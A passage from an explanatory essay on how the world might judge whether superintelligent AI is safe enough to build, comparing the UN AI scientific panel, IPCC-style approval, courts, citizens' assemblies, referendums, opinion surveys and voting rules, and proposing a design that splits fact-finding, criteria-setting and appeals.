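This is easy to remedy. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its declarations too, with a standing committee to decide when a member must step aside. They also propose pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report. The panel should have taken these steps before it judged its first company. It warns about AI companies whose claims nobody can check, so readers are entitled to check its own members' interests.

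### What line-by-line approval costs

Governments have much more control over the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. They approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and every government in the room must agree to every sentence. The scientists who wrote the underlying report are also there and can reject wording that contradicts it. At the 1995 meeting in Madrid, the scientists' draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the participants settled on "discernible".

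A government that has approved a sentence in a report can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign professors. In the International Court of Justice's climate case, the participating governments generally accepted the IPCC's reports as the best available science, though they disagreed about much else.

Approval is slow, however, and governments use it to remove things they dislike. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. In 2014 governments deleted charts of emissions by country income level from one summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. In 2023 the final approval session ran about two days over, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before it ended.

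At that speed, an AI panel would describe models nobody uses any more. The UN's panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after OpenAI disclosed it. Under IPCC rules, the American government could have held up every sentence about an American company. But no government approved the brief, so governments can ignore it.

According to Oweke, during the talks that created the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it and more influence over who joined. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators then left the rules of procedure almost blank, so the panel has to write its own.

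The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise before the panel existed. Experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could then review it and add notes. Governments could use the notes to object publicly without changing the experts' text. Readers would learn which governments disagreed and why, which they can't learn when diplomats weaken a sentence until everyone accepts it. The UN panel could adopt this approach in its next annual report, due in May 2027.

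### Courts, assemblies and referendums

Courts hear both sides and publish their reasons, and people who are not powerful can bring a case. But courts usually act only after somebody has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. In 2008 two men asked an American federal court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed that the men could not sue, because they had shown no credible threat of harm and the US government did not control the collider. The physicists were right that the collider was safe, but the case shows how hard it would be to get a court to examine a global risk before any harm occurs, even if the danger were real.

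International courts need the consent of governments. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. The court could still give an advisory opinion on AI if the General Assembly asked for one, as it did on climate change. Courts are better suited to hearing appeals against decisions made under agreed criteria than to choosing the criteria.

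In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to a few hundred people chosen by lottery hear evidence and discuss a question over several weekends. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, and 64% recommended allowing it for any reason. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. So the assembly was a good guide to what the public would accept, although campaigners on the losing side disputed how balanced its evidence had been. A global assembly of 100 people met online before the 2021 climate summit, but governments had not promised to do anything with its conclusions.

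A referendum gives everyone a vote, but whoever writes the question strongly influences the answer. In 1980 Swedish voters chose among three plans for nuclear power, all of which would eventually have ended it. Parliament set 2010 as the final year, but Sweden still runs reactors. If people are to vote on superintelligence, they need an option they support and a government that will carry it out.

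### Whose consensus and whose buy-in

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would give both scientists and the public a say. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, kept it to one sentence, which helped people with very different politics to sign. The Statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a consensus, which publics have to agree, or who would announce that both conditions hold.

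By any reasonable reading, the scientific condition is not met today. When the UN panel's report came out in July, Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). But science never gives guarantees, so the condition needs a numerical threshold. Experts could at least agree or disagree that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

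The choice of experts can decide the result. Suppose 80% of 1,000 company engineers think a system is safe enough, but only 30% of 200 independent safety researchers do. Counted together, 72% of the experts say yes. If the two groups are weighted equally, the figure falls to 55%. The engineers know more about the system, but they may also own shares in the company. A stricter test would require a large majority in each group, so that neither could outvote the other.

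Several surveys published in 2025 covered questions close to the Statement's. The Future of Life Institute and Gallup asked Americans how AI should be developed. The Pew Research Center compared the views of the American public with those of AI specialists. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers.

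| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever; 5% wanted fast development without regulation |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 9% preferred speed |
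| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | 17% of the public and 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over 20 years |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | 70% thought AI needed regulation; 57% trusted AI in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 researchers, mostly academics | 70% opposed halting research towards AGI until it could be made fully safe |

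Most Americans want superhuman AI delayed until it is safe, while most of these researchers oppose stopping work towards AGI. The two groups may disagree less than it seems. The Future of Life Institute asked Americans about *developing* a superhuman system, whereas the AAAI asked about *research* and made full safety the condition, which is a very high bar. In the AAAI survey, 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to pursue AGI directly. Many researchers seem to want to keep studying AGI but don't think anybody should rush to build it.

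The polls also provide little evidence of what people would accept in exchange. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, did not ask people to weigh a delay against earlier cures for disease. Gallup had no campaign to support and mentioned slower progress in its question, so its 80% is better evidence that Americans would tolerate some delay, though it doesn't show how long.

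Self-selected groups, such as the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk, are an even worse guide. The signatures of AI employees on *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is widespread in the industry, but nobody knows what share of their colleagues agree.

None of these surveys comes close to measuring the whole world's buy-in, and even if one did, an average would be misleading. About 35% of people live in India and China. If 85% of them supported going ahead and only 45% of everyone else did, worldwide support would be 59%, even though most people elsewhere were opposed. Australia addresses this problem by changing its constitution only if a majority of voters agree both nationwide and in most states. A test of buy-in for superintelligence could similarly require majority support both worldwide and in most countries, measured after people have heard the best arguments on both sides.

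### Rival powers

The American government has refused to let anyone else judge. When the Assembly approved the UN panel, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might sway, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way", according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. But approving the panel cedes no authority over AI, because the panel has none, and China has two of the 40 seats, the same as the United States. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since critics who want more international regulation also want to see how the panel works. Other governments have doubts about particular members. Ukraine, for example, raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to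 the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries, and the proposal focused more on cooperation than on inspecting developers. As a judge, the organization has the same weakness as the United States, because its host government also has domestic companies competing to develop AI.

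Few of the governments behind the Call for Control are home to a frontier developer, so they have less money at stake and are more credible judges than either superpower, though many rely on the United States for defence and on American companies for AI. They also appointed themselves as judges. Their exposure to the danger gives them a right to be heard, but about 170 countries that haven't signed have the same right for the same reason.

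The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from the major talks on AI governance. When the panel's members were approved, Iran said the voice of developing countries "must be heard", and China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI expertise. The talks in Geneva in July were broader, with 170 countries taking part, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora. The two co-leads want a trust fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries, because a vote is of little use to a government that can't afford to send anyone who understands the question.

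In the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, a two-thirds majority could represent only about 8% of the world's people. Weighting votes by money can give one country a veto. The United States has about 16% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. The ozone treaty uses a better rule. Its members can tighten a deadline only with a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. For AI, one group could be the countries where frontier developers and their main chip suppliers are based, and the other could be all remaining countries, so that neither group could impose a level of risk on the other.

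### Dividing the work

In 2023, OpenAI proposed a single international authority, similar to the IAEA. It would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The Call for Control also asks governments to explore creating an institution, though with fewer powers. A single body can act quickly, but whoever gains influence over it controls both the evidence and the standard, and can quietly relax the standard to suit the evidence.

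One way to divide the work of judging is to have independent experts establish the facts and a body representing countries set the criteria, and to let those affected appeal.

| Design | Who finds the facts | Who sets the criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company | The company judges itself |
| National licensing | A national institute | A national government | Foreigners bear the risk without a say |
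| Single world agency | The agency | The agency | One captured body spoils everything |
| Approval as at the IPCC | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | Governments, in separate talks | Slow, and any government can object |
| World referendum | Whoever briefs the voters | Voters | Too slow for each new model |
| Divided design | Independent experts | A representative body | Facts and values are hard to keep apart |

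Suppose the representative body sets a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company asks to train a more capable model. The experts estimate that the risk is between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 4,000. The ceiling lies inside that range, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether to allow the training. If the experts decide to use their middle estimate, they make a value judgment without anyone noticing. The representative body therefore has to decide beforehand how sure the experts must be, for instance by requiring a 90% chance that the true risk is below the ceiling. The experts should also send back any other question that depends on values.

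Now suppose the experts approve the model, but Indonesia appeals because the experts tested its safeguards only in English. This would be a serious objection, since the UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. An appeal board could order new tests, but it shouldn't replace the experts' estimate with its own. The model would have to wait for the board's decision, because some harms can't be undone. Companies and patients' groups could also appeal against a refusal. To stop opponents from blocking a model forever, the board could require new evidence and decide within, say, 60 days.

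Appeals are also easy to sabotage. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI appeal board would need members who stay in office until someone replaces them.

A powerful country would lose some control of its own industry, and might object to that, but it would also gain some control over everyone else's. The ozone treaty has divided the work similarly for more than thirty years, with scientists reporting and governments setting the deadlines. The smallpox commissions included sceptics from neighbouring countries. An AI panel could likewise reserve seats for sceptical experts from countries that have no frontier developer and would gain little from a careless approval.

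The divided design still needs someone to enforce its decisions. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety as part of their collective security, not only as a matter for companies. That could make it a subject for the UN Security Council, which can bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. They can also veto candidates for Secretary-General, the official who will recommend the panel's next members. António Guterres is about to step down, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls building on the panel's July report a key task for his successor.

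The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines have power over developers, but that doesn't entitle the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to decide how much risk the world should run. They would have a much stronger claim if they withheld chips only after a representative body had found a violation.

Without the United States, the other governments could still set criteria for models sold in their own countries, and nobody disputes their right to do so. They couldn't stop a dangerous training run in California, but a company would have to think about losing customers in Germany, Canada and Australia at once.
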